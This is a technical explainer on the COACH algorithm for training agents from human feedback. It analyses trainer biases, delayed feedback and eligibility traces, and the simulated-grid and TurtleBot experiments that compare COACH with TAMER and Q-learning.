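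Newer data point the same way but are inconclusive. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspected that people praise exploration early on and penalise it later, once they expect the agent to head for its goal. They examined recordings of 50 people giving continuous feedback to agents learning three visual games, for five to ten minutes per game. They plotted short clips of play with similar clips close together, and neighbouring clips often had very different scores. The pattern was clear in two games and weaker in the third, a bowling game. The plots don't show when people gave the scores, though, so inattention could produce the same scatter as rising standards.

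To remedy this, they compare only clips from the same ten consecutive ratings, which span about five seconds, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. The standard then cancels out of the comparison. This fits the theory, because the COACH update also removes the standard on average, even if it drifts during the session, as long as it is the same for every action.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

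Real feedback will never equal $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$ exactly, but some errors do little harm. Random errors that average to zero add noise without changing the average update, and so do offsets shared by all the actions in a state. Multiplying every signal by the same positive number only changes the effective learning rate.

A bias for or against a particular action does not cancel. In the earlier robot example, turning away, waiting and driving forward are worth 0, 1 and 3. If the trainer is nervous about collisions and takes one point off whenever the robot drives forward, driving forward still gets the best feedback, and the robot still learns it, only more slowly. If the trainer takes off 2.5 points, driving forward looks worse than waiting, and the robot learns to wait. The robot learns the wrong action here when the bias exceeds 2, the gap between the best action and the runner-up.

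The relative size of the trainer's feedback also matters if the agent uses the same parameters in different situations. In an invented example, a robot moves along a corridor where there is sometimes a vase and sometimes a cushion on the floor. Its camera can't tell them apart, so it has the same probability of going round either one instead of driving on. Vases make up 40% of the objects it meets, and for them going round is better by 10. Cushions make up the other 60%, and for them driving on is better by 1 because it saves a little time. The robot's choice doesn't affect what it meets next.

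With two actions, the average push towards going round is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the feedback for going round and for driving on, where $p$ is the probability of going round. A trainer who can see the object and sends the true advantages produces a difference of +10 at a vase and −1 at a cushion. If the trainer instead sends only +1 for the better action and −1 for the worse one, the differences are +2 and −2.

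| Object | Share of visits | Difference, true advantages | Difference, signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 40% | +10 | +2 |
| Cushion | 60% | −1 | −2 |
| Weighted average | | +3.4 | −0.4 |

At $p = 0.5$, the average push towards going round is +0.85 with the first trainer's true advantages and −0.1 with the second trainer's signs. The first trainer's robot learns to go round everything and gains an average of 4 per object, counting the worse action as zero. The second trainer's robot learns to drive on, gains 0.6, and breaks every vase. The second trainer never sent a wrong signal, but signs give a cushion the same weight as a vase, so the robot learns the action that suits the more common object. With these stakes, that is the worse choice whenever vases make up between about 9% and 50% of the objects.

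Crude grading, such as the TurtleBot trainer's extra +4, is enough to fix the problem. If the trainer gives the +4 only for going round vases, the difference at a vase becomes 5, the weighted average becomes +0.8, and the robot learns to go round.

Sign-only feedback would also be safe if the robot could recognise vases and had separate preferences for each situation. Within a single state, the average update raises the preference for every action with a positive advantage and lowers it for every action with a negative one, and each of those changes increases the expected return. When states share parameters, losing the relative sizes of the advantages can reverse the direction of the update. Sharing parameters is normal. The robot's policy used one set of weights on image features for every view, and a neural network shares nearly all of its parameters across states. The version of COACH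 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* combines such a network with sign-only feedback, so it has both features of the corridor example.

Sharing can also make errors harmless. Sutton and colleagues showed that an approximate critic gives the right gradient if its error is orthogonal to the gradient of the policy, meaning that the errors cancel when weighted by how the policy can change. A corridor trainer who ignores cushions and treats a vase as worth 8.5 gives the wrong feedback for both objects, but the average update is exactly right because 40% of 8.5 is 3.4.

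The free offset, on the other hand, depends on the exact form of the update, and the TurtleBot did not use the form in the theorem. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the action preferences directly, along the gradient of the preference instead of the gradient of the policy, because this communicates preferences faster. With one adjustable preference per action, the average change is then $\pi(a \mid s) f(s,a)$, without the subtraction of the average feedback. If the feedback is a true advantage, its average is zero and the two rules agree. If the trainer is generous, they don't. Take the robot's advantages under its early policy and add one point of praise to each:

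| Action | Probability | Feedback | Average change, policy gradient | Average change, direct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.32 | +0.48 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 1.6 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Drive forward | 0.1 | 3.6 | +0.26 | +0.36 |

Under the direct rule, turning away gains the most, because the robot does it most often and gets a little praise each time. Knox and Stone found that most people praise more than they criticise, so this error is realistic. The robot's trainer, one of the co-authors, deliberately gave less praise as the robot learned, which keeps the average feedback close to zero, but a newcomer might not do this.

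### Knowing what the agent will do next

Trainers see only the agent's behaviour, so MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people model its policy and how much those models differ from the actual policy.

If the trainer thinks the dog is better than it is, the estimate of $V^\pi(s)$ is too high, and the feedback for every action in that state is too low by the same amount. This error cancels in the expected policy gradient. Errors in $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which depends on what the agent will do after the action, generally do not cancel, because they can differ between actions. For example, if the trainer expects the robot to turn towards the ball once it is through a door, but it drives into the far wall instead, the praise for going through the door is too high, while the feedback for the alternatives may be correct. The dog study concerned people's sense of what the dog usually did, which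 on this account they can get wrong without biasing the update.

Hilpert and colleagues found that observers follow an agent's overall progress quite well. They showed 34 people clips from the early, middle and late stages of two simulated robots' training. One robot had to clean a room without breaking furniture, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. People gave higher estimates of how much each robot had learned as time went on. They also rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the slower one later, which matched the real learning curves.

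The same people were much less reliable about how the robots worked. One said of the cleaning robot that "it split the room into four quadrants", but it was a simple program that learns a value for each move in each square. In a smaller, earlier interview study, an observer thought that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", though its reward did not include safety. A trainer who thinks the agent has a plan will expect it to carry the plan out, and will overrate the actions that would begin it.

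People also find it easier to judge an agent's progress when it has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell when their feedback has made an agent worse. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected the actions they disagreed with. The system then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies agreed best with the corrections. Most participants watched both the old and new policies in action, then chose between them. The researchers had warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

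When the update made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, participants who had compared the policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who compared them on a board chosen to bring out the difference were right 72.7% of the time. When the update helped, the first group was more accurate, with 89.8% correct against 77.7%. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume that feedback helps.

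A COACH trainer is in a similar position to the first group, since the trainer sees the agent only in the situations it reaches. The comparison is not exact, because Solomon and colleagues' agent jumped from one complete policy to another, whereas COACH changes its policy in small steps while the trainer watches. People in the study also judged whole policies, not single actions. But a COACH agent's parameters are shared across situations, so a correction in one can change its behaviour in another that the trainer hasn't seen for several minutes. The trainer's idea of what happens after an action will then be out of date.

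Instead of predicting what the agent will do, trainers may judge each action as if the agent would behave perfectly afterwards. This seems natural for someone with a target policy in mind. The 2017 guarantee doesn't cover such feedback, because it reflects the values of the target policy and not those of the current one. It can still work if the agent has separate preferences for each state, because each state is then a fixed choice between actions whose feedback never changes, and the average update favours the best action. At the two junctions, it even works better than perfect advantage feedback. A trainer who assumes that the robot will finish properly rates a first left at 10 and a first right at 6, and the robot learns to go left both times from any starting probability above 12.5%, compared with 37.5% under perfect advantage feedback.

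It fails when the agent can never behave as assumed. Suppose the corridor robot's quickest route passes a shelf of vases, and a robot able to recognise a vase would take it safely. A trainer who judges by that standard will keep praising the turn towards the shelf, and the robot, which still can't tell a vase from a cushion, will keep making that turn.

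## How does late or sparse feedback reach the action it was meant for?

The basic COACH update applies each feedback signal to the action just before it. On the TurtleBot, that is almost never the action the trainer was judging, because the robot starts a new action every 33 milliseconds and a person's feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. By then the robot has begun 6 to 24 more actions. MacGlashan and colleagues take the delay figure from W. Bradley Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*. Feedback is also sparse, since a trainer can't comment on 30 actions a second.

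One remedy is to slow the agent down. In Knox and Stone's experience, trainers can label individual actions when the actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. However, slowing a simulation can change the nature of the task, and some physical tasks, such as flying a helicopter, can't be done in slow motion. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. Their Real-time COACH, designed for fast decisions, shifts each feedback signal back in time and then spreads it over a stretch of recent actions.

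### The algorithm, line by line

Real-time COACH starts with a policy, a learning rate $\alpha$, a delay $d$ measured in steps, and a set of decay factors $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For each $\lambda$ the agent keeps an eligibility trace $e_\lambda$, which is a list of numbers as long as $\theta$ and begins at zero. Every step then goes as follows:

1. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from its current policy and carries it out.
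2. It observes the next state, adds up any signals that the trainer sent during the step to get $f_{t+1}$, and notes which $\lambda$ the trainer chose.
3. It shrinks every trace by its own factor $\lambda'$ and adds the score of the action it took $d$ steps ago: $e_{\lambda'} \leftarrow \lambda' e_{\lambda'} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})$.
4. It changes the policy along the trace that the trainer chose: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha f_{t+1} e_\lambda$.

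When the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change, but the third line still updates the traces, so they keep a fading record of the agent's actions. The trainer's next button press then applies to the whole record. If the agent has only one trace and both $\lambda$ and $d$ are 0, the record contains only the latest action and the algorithm reduces to the basic update.

The eligibility trace fades exponentially. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an action's weight halves about every 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds on the robot. MacGlashan and colleagues keep several traces because a trainer may want to comment on the last moment or on a long stretch of behaviour. The trainer can choose a trace explicitly, or the size of the feedback signal can determine it. On the robot, +1 and −1 used the trace with $\lambda = 0.95$, and +4 used one with $\lambda = 0.9999$.

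The sum in the second line lets a trainer with few buttons send a stronger signal by pressing repeatedly, an idea that MacGlashan and colleagues took from Knox and Stone. The robot's time steps are as short as 33 milliseconds, too short for anyone to press twice, so there repeated presses add up mostly through the policy change that each one causes.

### What a press does on average

A press now changes the probabilities of dozens of actions, though the trainer may have meant only one of them. MacGlashan and colleagues say that traces help apply feedback to the relevant actions, but they do not derive the average update, so the derivation below is a reconstruction.

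Suppose that the trainer takes $D$ steps to react, so that $f_{t+1}$ is exactly the advantage of $a_{t-D}$ in state $s_{t-D}$. Suppose also that the policy changes so slowly that we can treat it as fixed over the length of the trace. Writing the trace out as a sum gives the average update, before the learning rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1} e_\lambda] = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, \mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_{t-D}, a_{t-D})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d-k} \mid s_{t-d-k})\right]$$

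For actions that came before the one the trainer judged, the product of score and advantage averages to zero. This is because their scores are already fixed when the robot arrives in $s_{t-D}$, and the advantage averages to zero over the robot's possible next actions. Shah and colleagues rely on the same fact in the convergence proof for their own variant.

For actions that came after the judged one, the roles swap. The advantage is now fixed, and the later score averages to zero over the robot's later draws. Only the judged action is left:

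$$\mathbb{E}[f_{t+1} e_\lambda] = \lambda^{D-d}\, \mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_{t-D}, a_{t-D})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-D} \mid s_{t-D})\right] \quad \text{if } D \ge d$$

A late press affects many actions, but on average it teaches the robot about the right one, and the only loss is a smaller update. With 33-millisecond steps, a shift of $d = 6$ steps and a decay of $\lambda = 0.95$, a press after 0.2 seconds has its full weight of 1. A press after 0.5 seconds is 15 steps late, nine more than the shift allows for, so its weight is $0.95^9 = 0.63$. After 0.8 seconds the weight is $0.95^{18} = 0.40$. A trainer who presses at 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 seconds gives the action a total weight of about 1.5, compared with 1 for a single prompt press and 0.63 for the first of the three alone.

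When $D$ is smaller than $d$, on average the robot learns nothing from a press. The judged action's score has not yet entered the trace, so every score in the trace belongs to an earlier action, and those terms average to zero. The signal has ended by the time the judged action's score enters. A trainer who sees a good turn coming and presses as it begins will have this problem, because anticipation makes the delay very short.

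Overestimating the delay therefore does more harm than underestimating it, and the safe choice for $d$ is the fastest plausible reaction. The robot's six-step delay is 0.198 seconds, at the bottom of the reported range. Knox and Stone made a similar choice for TAMER, which gives no credit to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before the signal. They based this limit on Hockley's study of response times in visual search.

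The right delay $d$ depends on the task as well as the trainer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where each step lasted just over a second, a delay of one step worked well. That delay suits trainers who wait to see where an action leads. But a person can also react to the start of such a long action while it is still going on, and with $d = 1$ the algorithm would not credit that feedback to the action.

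### The price in noise

The wrong actions cancel only over many presses. On a single press they can easily outweigh the right one.

Consider an invented robot that chooses between two actions every 33 milliseconds, with equal probability and independently of its earlier choices. The trainer sends +1 for the better action and −1 for the worse. In the score, the entry for the better action's preference is +0.5 when the robot takes that action and −0.5 when it takes the other. If every press reached the right action, each would raise that preference by 0.5, before the learning rate. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a press half a second late, the average rise is only 0.32, and the scores of all the other actions add noise with a standard deviation of 1.57. About 42% of presses would move the preference the wrong way. It would take about 25 presses for the average total rise to equal the standard deviation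 of the total noise, and about 100 for it to be twice as large.

A higher $\lambda$ preserves more of the push but lets in more noise. If the press arrives $m$ steps later than the shift allows for, the best compromise for this robot is $\lambda^2 = m/(m+1)$. For a delay of half a second, $m$ is 9, which gives $\lambda = 0.949$. MacGlashan and colleagues do not explain how they chose 0.95, but it almost exactly matches this value.

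Reaction times also vary from press to press. The next table covers the same invented robot when delays are equally likely to be anything from 6 to 24 steps and presses come at least a second apart. The last column gives the number of presses at which the push equals the noise. The figures come from a calculation, not an experiment.

| Shift $d$ | $\lambda$ | Average weight on the judged action | Presses needed |
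|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.95 | 0.48 | 43 |
| 6 (0.2 s) | 0.95 | 0.66 | 23 |
| 15 (0.5 s) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 56 |
| 24 (0.8 s) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3,700 |
| 6 (0.2 s) | 0 | 0.05 | 360 |

Setting the delay to the middle of the range is worse than ignoring it, because the robot gets nothing from presses that come in under half a second. Setting it to the slowest reaction does not work. The last row shows that the shift needs a trace, because a shift alone works only for presses that come exactly six steps late.

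TAMER instead starts from a probability distribution over how long people take to respond, and gives each recent action credit equal to the probability that the signal was about it. Knox and Stone spread the probability evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds in their mountain car experiments, where actions came about every 150 milliseconds. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. Knox and Stone assume that every signal is about a single action, which they admit will sometimes be wrong.

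On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER with credit spread evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before each feedback signal. If COACH spread its signals this way, the invented robot would need 18 presses instead of 23. The even window is a little better because it matches the assumed delays exactly, but the agent has to remember its last 24 actions and what it saw when it took them, while a trace needs only a single running sum.

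This invented robot probably makes the problem look worse than it is. An agent that takes one action 95% of the time has a score of only 0.05 for that action, so the noise falls as the agent settles on one action. Trainers also often mean their feedback for a whole movement, not for a thirtieth of a second of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* lists the trainer's ability to critique whole sequences of actions as an advantage of traces.

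The long trace is much noisier. Two minutes into a session, a trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$ still holds the first action at about 70% of its original weight. If the invented robot used the learning rate of 0.05 from the 2017 simulations, a single +4 at that point would typically move each of its two preferences by about 5, in a direction set mostly by chance, and the robot would then take the same action nearly every time. A trainer can use such a signal sensibly only after a long run of good behaviour, when most of the actions in the trace are worth reinforcing.

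### Where the cancellation breaks down

The derivation requires feedback that averages to zero in every state. The basic update also tolerates an offset that is the same for all actions in a state, because that offset cancels. With an eligibility trace, an offset that differs between states does not cancel. If a trainer adds two points to every signal whenever the robot is near the ball, the feedback there averages +2, and some of that reaches the earlier actions that brought the robot to the ball, rewarding it for getting there. An offset that is the same for all states and actions still cancels, as long as the robot's actions don't affect when training stops.

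Half of the argument also did not apply to the TurtleBot, because its learning rule changed the action preferences directly. The gradient of a preference, unlike the score, does not average to zero, so the terms for later actions need not vanish. When the trainer praises a turn half a second late, the trace gives nine newer actions more weight than the turn. If a good turn usually leads to driving forward, praise for the turn will also strengthen driving forward. That may often be what the trainer wants, but the result is no longer an estimate of the advantage.

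Old scores can also cause problems. The third line of the algorithm calculates a past action's score with the agent's current parameters, but scores average to zero only when calculated for the policy that chose the actions. Suppose the robot recently took an action 10% of the time and now takes it half the time. The recalculated score for that action's preference would average −0.4 over the old choices. The policy is unlikely to change this much over six steps, but it easily could over the minutes that an action stays in the long trace. The trace would then contain scores calculated for a policy the robot no longer follows.

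### Comment or reward

Some trainers will send something quite different from the advantage, such as the reward that defines the task. Suppose that the trainer reacts instantly, so that no shift is needed, and that the policy again changes slowly. Each reward acts on all the earlier actions in the trace. Adding up the updates over a session and grouping them by action instead of by reward gives

$$\sum_t r_{t+1} \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-k} \mid s_{t-k}) = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j) \left( r_{j+1} + \lambda r_{j+2} + \lambda^2 r_{j+3} + \dots \right)$$

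The bracket on the right is the return from action $j$ onwards, with $\lambda$ in place of the discount factor $\gamma$. Shah and colleagues regroup the sum in the same way for their episodic variant, which sets $\lambda$ to 1 and discounts separately. They warn that $\lambda$ is not a full substitute for $\gamma$, which also determines how heavily later states count.

With $\lambda = 0$ the bracket contains only the next signal, and COACH treats it as feedback on one action. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, COACH treats signals as rewards to accumulate. MacGlashan and colleagues saw the difference in a simulated grid where the agent got +5 for reaching the goal and nothing for ordinary steps. COACH did poorly with $\lambda = 0$ but reached reasonable behaviour with $\lambda = 0.9$. The shortest safe route takes nine moves, so the first move receives $0.9^8 = 43\%$ of the final reward, or about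 2.2 points, at $\lambda = 0.9$ and none at $\lambda = 0$.

When the feedback is the true advantage, the later terms in the bracket average to zero, so on average an action is credited with its own advantage whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 0.95. The same trace can therefore serve trainers who send advantages and trainers who send rewards, and neither has to say which they are sending. The value of $\lambda$ changes more than the size of the average update only when later feedback does not average to zero.

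On the robot, the two buttons for praise reached back over very different lengths of time. A +1 applied mostly to the last second, since the weight of an action falls to 21% after a second at $\lambda = 0.95$. A +4 rewarded nearly everything the robot had done so far. This ties the size of a signal to its reach, which makes it awkward for a trainer to signal that one particular action matters a lot. The corridor trainer who needed a +4 for going round vases would also reinforce whatever the robot had been doing minutes before.

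Because $\lambda$ applies once per step, how quickly an action loses weight in real time also depends on the length of a step. The 2019 Minecraft agent had $\lambda = 0.35$ and steps of about a second, so an action kept about a third of its weight after one second. The robot had $\lambda = 0.95$, but its steps were so much shorter that an action kept only a fifth of its weight over the same time.

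### Trainers who comment selectively

Real trainers respond to some actions and not others. Random gaps in feedback do equally little harm with or without an eligibility trace. Responding only in some states doesn't matter either, as long as praise and criticism balance in those states. Selective feedback causes problems when the trainer's decision to respond depends on whether the action was good.

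A robot is at a junction. To the right is a ball, which it already knows how to approach, and to the left is a room where it still has a lot to learn. The trainer sends +1 for going right and −1 for going left. If the robot goes right, the trainer gives no more feedback, because the robot already approaches the ball well. In the room, every step is like the early choice between turning away, waiting and driving forward. The trainer praises the good actions in proportion to their advantages but gives no feedback on the bad ones. Multiplying each good action's probability by its advantage gives an average of $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 2.6 = 0.32$ points of praise per step. If the robot spends 20 steps in the room, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ about 3.9 points of that praise are credited to the decision to go left. With the initial −1, going left gets a total of 2.9, against 1 for going right,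 so the robot learns to go left.

If the trainer had also criticised turning away, the feedback in the room would have averaged to zero and the robot would have learned to go right. With $\lambda = 0$, it would have learned to go right even from a trainer who only praised. Diminishing returns make the problem worse, because the trainer praises the robot less wherever it has already learned what to do. With a long trace, a trainer who only praises therefore draws the robot towards places where it still behaves badly.

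A trainer who mostly criticises creates the opposite bias. The two trainers in the Minecraft experiments, both co-authors of the paper, sent mostly negative signals at the start and fewer as the agent improved. A trace also applies criticism of clumsy behaviour in a room to the earlier decision to enter it, so the agent may learn to avoid the places where it most needs practice.

The length of the trace limits how much credit repeated praise can give to an earlier action. If a robot circles the room once every ten seconds, a signal at the end of a lap has practically no effect on how the lap began at $\lambda = 0.95$, but keeps 97% of its weight at $\lambda = 0.9999$. With the longer trace, a trainer who sent +4 after every lap and no negative feedback would credit the decision to start circling with about 130 points if the robot never stopped, while a single +4 for reaching the ball in ten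 seconds would add 3.9. Knox and Stone (2014) tried to make such loops of praise harmless, and in COACH they depend on which button the trainer chooses.

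## What did the first experiments show, in simulation and on a robot?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small simulated grid and then on a TurtleBot robot. In the grid, a program acted as the trainer and gave correct feedback immediately after every step, so they could change what the feedback meant while keeping everything else the same. On the robot, a person gave feedback by pressing buttons, with delays and only occasionally, and the results mostly describe what the robot learned to do.

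### A grid with simulated trainers

The grid is eight squares wide and five high. The agent starts in one corner and gets a reward of +5 for reaching the other end of the same edge, but it loses a point on each of the six squares in between. Walking straight there therefore gives a total reward of -1. The best route goes up one row, along it and down again at the end, which takes nine moves.

Each learning algorithm kept a table with one number for every action in every square, all starting at zero. The algorithms differed in what they did with a signal:

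- Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, treats the signal as reward. It moves the entry for the last action towards the signal plus the discounted value of the best action in the next square, and it always takes the action with the highest entry. The discount factor was 0.99 and the learning rate 0.2, the best of a handful of settings that MacGlashan and colleagues tried.
- TAMER, in a simplified form, applied each signal to the last action only, with a learning rate of 0.2. It took the action with the highest entry, except that on 20% of steps it chose at random.
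- COACH used the basic update and a softmax policy, with a learning rate of 0.05 and λ = 0, so each signal changed only the last action.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested each algorithm with three simulated trainers. The first sent the task's reward, which is zero for most moves. The second sent "action feedback": +1 whenever the move agreed with an optimal policy, +5 at the goal, −1 for a penalty square and 0 otherwise. The third had access to the agent's internals, worked out its current policy and sent the exact advantage of each move. They ran every pairing 99 times, stopped any episode after 1,000 steps, and plotted the median number of steps to the goal.

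| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Action feedback | Failed | Did best, by a little | Did well |
| Exact advantage | Floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did very badly for about 10 episodes; 29% of runs timed out in all 100 | Did best |

In every row, the algorithm built for that kind of feedback performed best. COACH did poorly with task reward because, without an eligibility trace, the +5 reward reinforces only the final move, and the agent keeps wandering until it happens to reach the goal. With λ = 0.9 it learned, though more slowly than Q-learning.

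Q-learning failed with action feedback because an agent could earn more by looping than by taking the best route, a problem Knox and Stone had already found in human feedback. From the square above the start, the best route brings seven signals of +1 and then the +5, worth 11.4 at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that steps right and then left forever gets +1 on every other move, which is worth 50.

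MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH "learns robustly in the face of multiple feedback strategies", but their evidence comes from two versions of the algorithm. They used λ = 0 for action feedback and advantages and needed λ = 0.9 for task reward. They do not report how the λ = 0.9 version did on the other two. It would probably manage action feedback, because when signals shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step, the route works out to be worth 7.6 and the loop only 5.3. With λ = 0.99, the loop would be worth more than the route again.

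Q-learning's trouble with the advantage is less obvious. In this grid every move has a certain outcome, so the advantage of a move is $r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Add the advantages up along a whole episode, discounting as usual, and the state values cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = G_0 - V^\pi(s_0)$$

The simulated trainer judged moves against the agent's current policy, so $V$ changed whenever that policy did, and Q-learning's table mixed signals that referred to different policies. If the trainer had kept judging against one fixed policy, Q-learning could have treated the signals as reward and still found the best route, because their total differs from the return only by the value of the starting square, which no action can change.

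The grid experiment gives little evidence about which algorithm suits human trainers. The last row of the table tests COACH under nearly the conditions its proof assumes, because no person could read an agent's policy and compute the exact advantage thirty or forty times per episode. The dog study had found that trainers' feedback depended on the learner's behaviour but did not match the advantage, so real trainers fall somewhere between the rows. Shah and colleagues later compared Q-learning and TAMER with their own variant of COACH.

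### Why some TAMER runs never recovered

The median curve doesn't show that 29% of TAMER runs failed, because more than half of the runs succeeded. With 99 runs, chance could move that failure rate several points either way, but not to zero. MacGlashan and colleagues give no failure rate for COACH.

They also do not diagnose the failures, but the update rules they print suggest a cause. TAMER normally moves its prediction towards the latest signal. The simplified version, as printed, adds 0.2 times the signal to the entry, so old praise stays in the entry until criticism cancels it.

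Suppose the agent is in the upper part of the grid and steps back and forth between two squares because early praise has left a total of 0.2 on each of those moves. It hardly ever reaches the goal, so both squares have a very low value, say 0.001. The trainer rightly criticises the pointless steps, but the advantage of each is only $0.99 \times 0.001 - 0.001 = -0.00001$. Reducing a total of 0.2 to zero then takes 100,000 signals, as many as there are steps in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. With TAMER's usual rule and the same learning rate, the old praise would shrink by a fifth with each signal, and the total would fall below zero after about 45 signals.

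If MacGlashan and colleagues ran the rule as printed, the simplification may explain part of TAMER's poor performance. If the formula is only shorthand for the usual rule, the poor performance has some other cause.

How each agent turns numbers into actions also matters. If one move has a total of 0.01 and the other three have zero, TAMER takes that move 85% of the time. COACH's softmax policy takes it 25.2% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, so faint early praise does not stop a COACH agent from exploring.

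### Teaching the TurtleBot

COACH faced a harder problem on the robot, because the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from a noisy camera image and the trainer could not see what the robot perceived. MacGlashan and colleagues hand-coded image features for the two objects in the room, a movable pink ball and a fixed cylinder with an orange top, and left learning the features to future work.

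The program first turned the camera picture into two channels, one for each object's colour, and added up each channel inside the squares of an 8 × 8 grid. It then passed every total $x$ through three units of the form

$$T_i(x) = \min(x / \phi_i,\ 1)$$

each with its own saturation point $\phi_i$. Suppose the saturation points are 10, 100 and 1,000. A distant ball that adds 20 to a square gives (1, 0.2, 0.02), while a close one that adds 500 gives (1, 1, 0.5). The units therefore work as a rough measure of distance.

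A final step kept the largest value within each 2 × 8 window of squares. If the windows were two columns wide and as tall as the picture, as a robot that has to turn towards things would need, they formed seven overlapping vertical strips. Seven strips, three units and two colours then give 42 numbers to describe the view. The preference for each action was a weighted sum of these features plus $\tanh(\theta_a)$, a learnable term that gives the robot a preference when it sees neither object.

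Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the robot could never give any action a very high probability when nothing was in view. Even with the last term at its maximum for one action and its minimum for the other four, a plain softmax gives that action a probability of 65%, which is enough to keep the robot turning until an object appears.

MacGlashan and colleagues taught five behaviours with the same settings:

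- Push–pull: drive to the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: drive to the ball.
- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Cylinder navigation: drive to the cylinder.

COACH learned all of the behaviors, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. The trainer used differential feedback, gave less praise as the robot improved, and never had to switch from a training phase to a testing phase.

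The trainer taught the back-and-forth behaviour in parts. With only the ball present, the robot learned to drive to it and turn away when close. It then learned the same with only the cylinder. When the trainer put both objects out, the robot turned away from one, saw the other and drove to it, and so went back and forth between them, although nobody had rewarded a full round trip. The separate feature weights for pink and orange help, because training with the cylinder leaves most of what the robot learned about the ball unchanged.

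### Leading the robot with a lure

The cylinder lesson used an animal-training method called lure training. The trainer teaches the animal to follow an object, uses the object to lead it through a more complicated behaviour, and then rewards that behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

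The button press was applied through the long eligibility trace, which decays by only about 30% over the 3,640 decisions of a two-minute session, so it credited the whole trip to the cylinder at almost full strength.

Why this should transfer the behaviour from the ball to the cylinder becomes clear from the robot's learning rule. Write $x_t$ for the features at step $t$ and $w_a$ for the weights of action $a$. The gradient of an action's preference with respect to its weights is just $x_t$, so, ignoring the delay, the part of the trace that belongs to action $a$ is

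$$e_a = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k\, x_{t-k}\, \mathbb{1}[a_{t-k} = a]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the robot took action $a$ at that step and 0 if it did not. This is a composite picture of everything the camera saw while the robot was doing $a$. On the trip, the ball decided what the robot did, but the cylinder was in the picture too. The +4 adds each composite to the matching weights, so an orange patch straight ahead now favours driving forward and an orange patch off to one side favours turning towards it. Once the orange features have enough weight of their own, the trainer can take the ball away.

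By the same formula, a +1 gives recent actions about 20 actions' worth of credit in total, because the weights 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on add up to 20. A +4 gives far more. Two minutes into a session, the weights in the long trace add up to about 3,050, and the button multiplies them by four. One press therefore gives as much total credit as about 610 presses of +1, and some of it goes to the robot's early mistakes as well as the trip. Clearing the trace before the trip would have kept credit from those mistakes, but MacGlashan and colleagues do not report whether they did so.

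TAMER has no equivalent of COACH's long trace. Each feedback signal applied to only about 18 recent actions, and TAMER failed to learn from the lure.

### How TAMER forgot what it had learned

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER because, to their knowledge, no other algorithm for learning from human feedback had succeeded on a similar robot. Using the same features, TAMER learned push–pull, hiding and ball following, but failed at both behaviours that the trainer taught in stages. It tended to forget throughout, so the trainer had to repeat feedback for earlier decisions after each new one. In the back-and-forth task, training with the cylinder degraded what TAMER had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

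To show what was going wrong, the researchers set up a case in which TAMER reliably forgot earlier training. The robot was supposed to stay put whenever the ball was in view and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught the first behavior with many rapid button presses, then taught the second, and then put both objects in front of the robot. The robot correctly stayed put, but after the trainer praised it with a single +1, it drove forward.

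In TAMER, a single press can lower a high prediction enough to reverse the robot's choice, because the press is divided among many recent actions and each becomes a separate training example. Each 33-millisecond action receives about 5.5% of the press's value, which is its share of a 0.6-second window. Suppose that the trainer pressed four times per window when teaching the robot to stay and twice per window when teaching it to drive forward. The predictions are then 0.22 for staying and 0.11 for driving. If the trainer now presses once while the robot stays, each of the last 18 actions is assigned 0.055. If each example closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and 0.055, the prediction for staying falls below 0.11 after 11 examples, and the robot chooses to drive forward.

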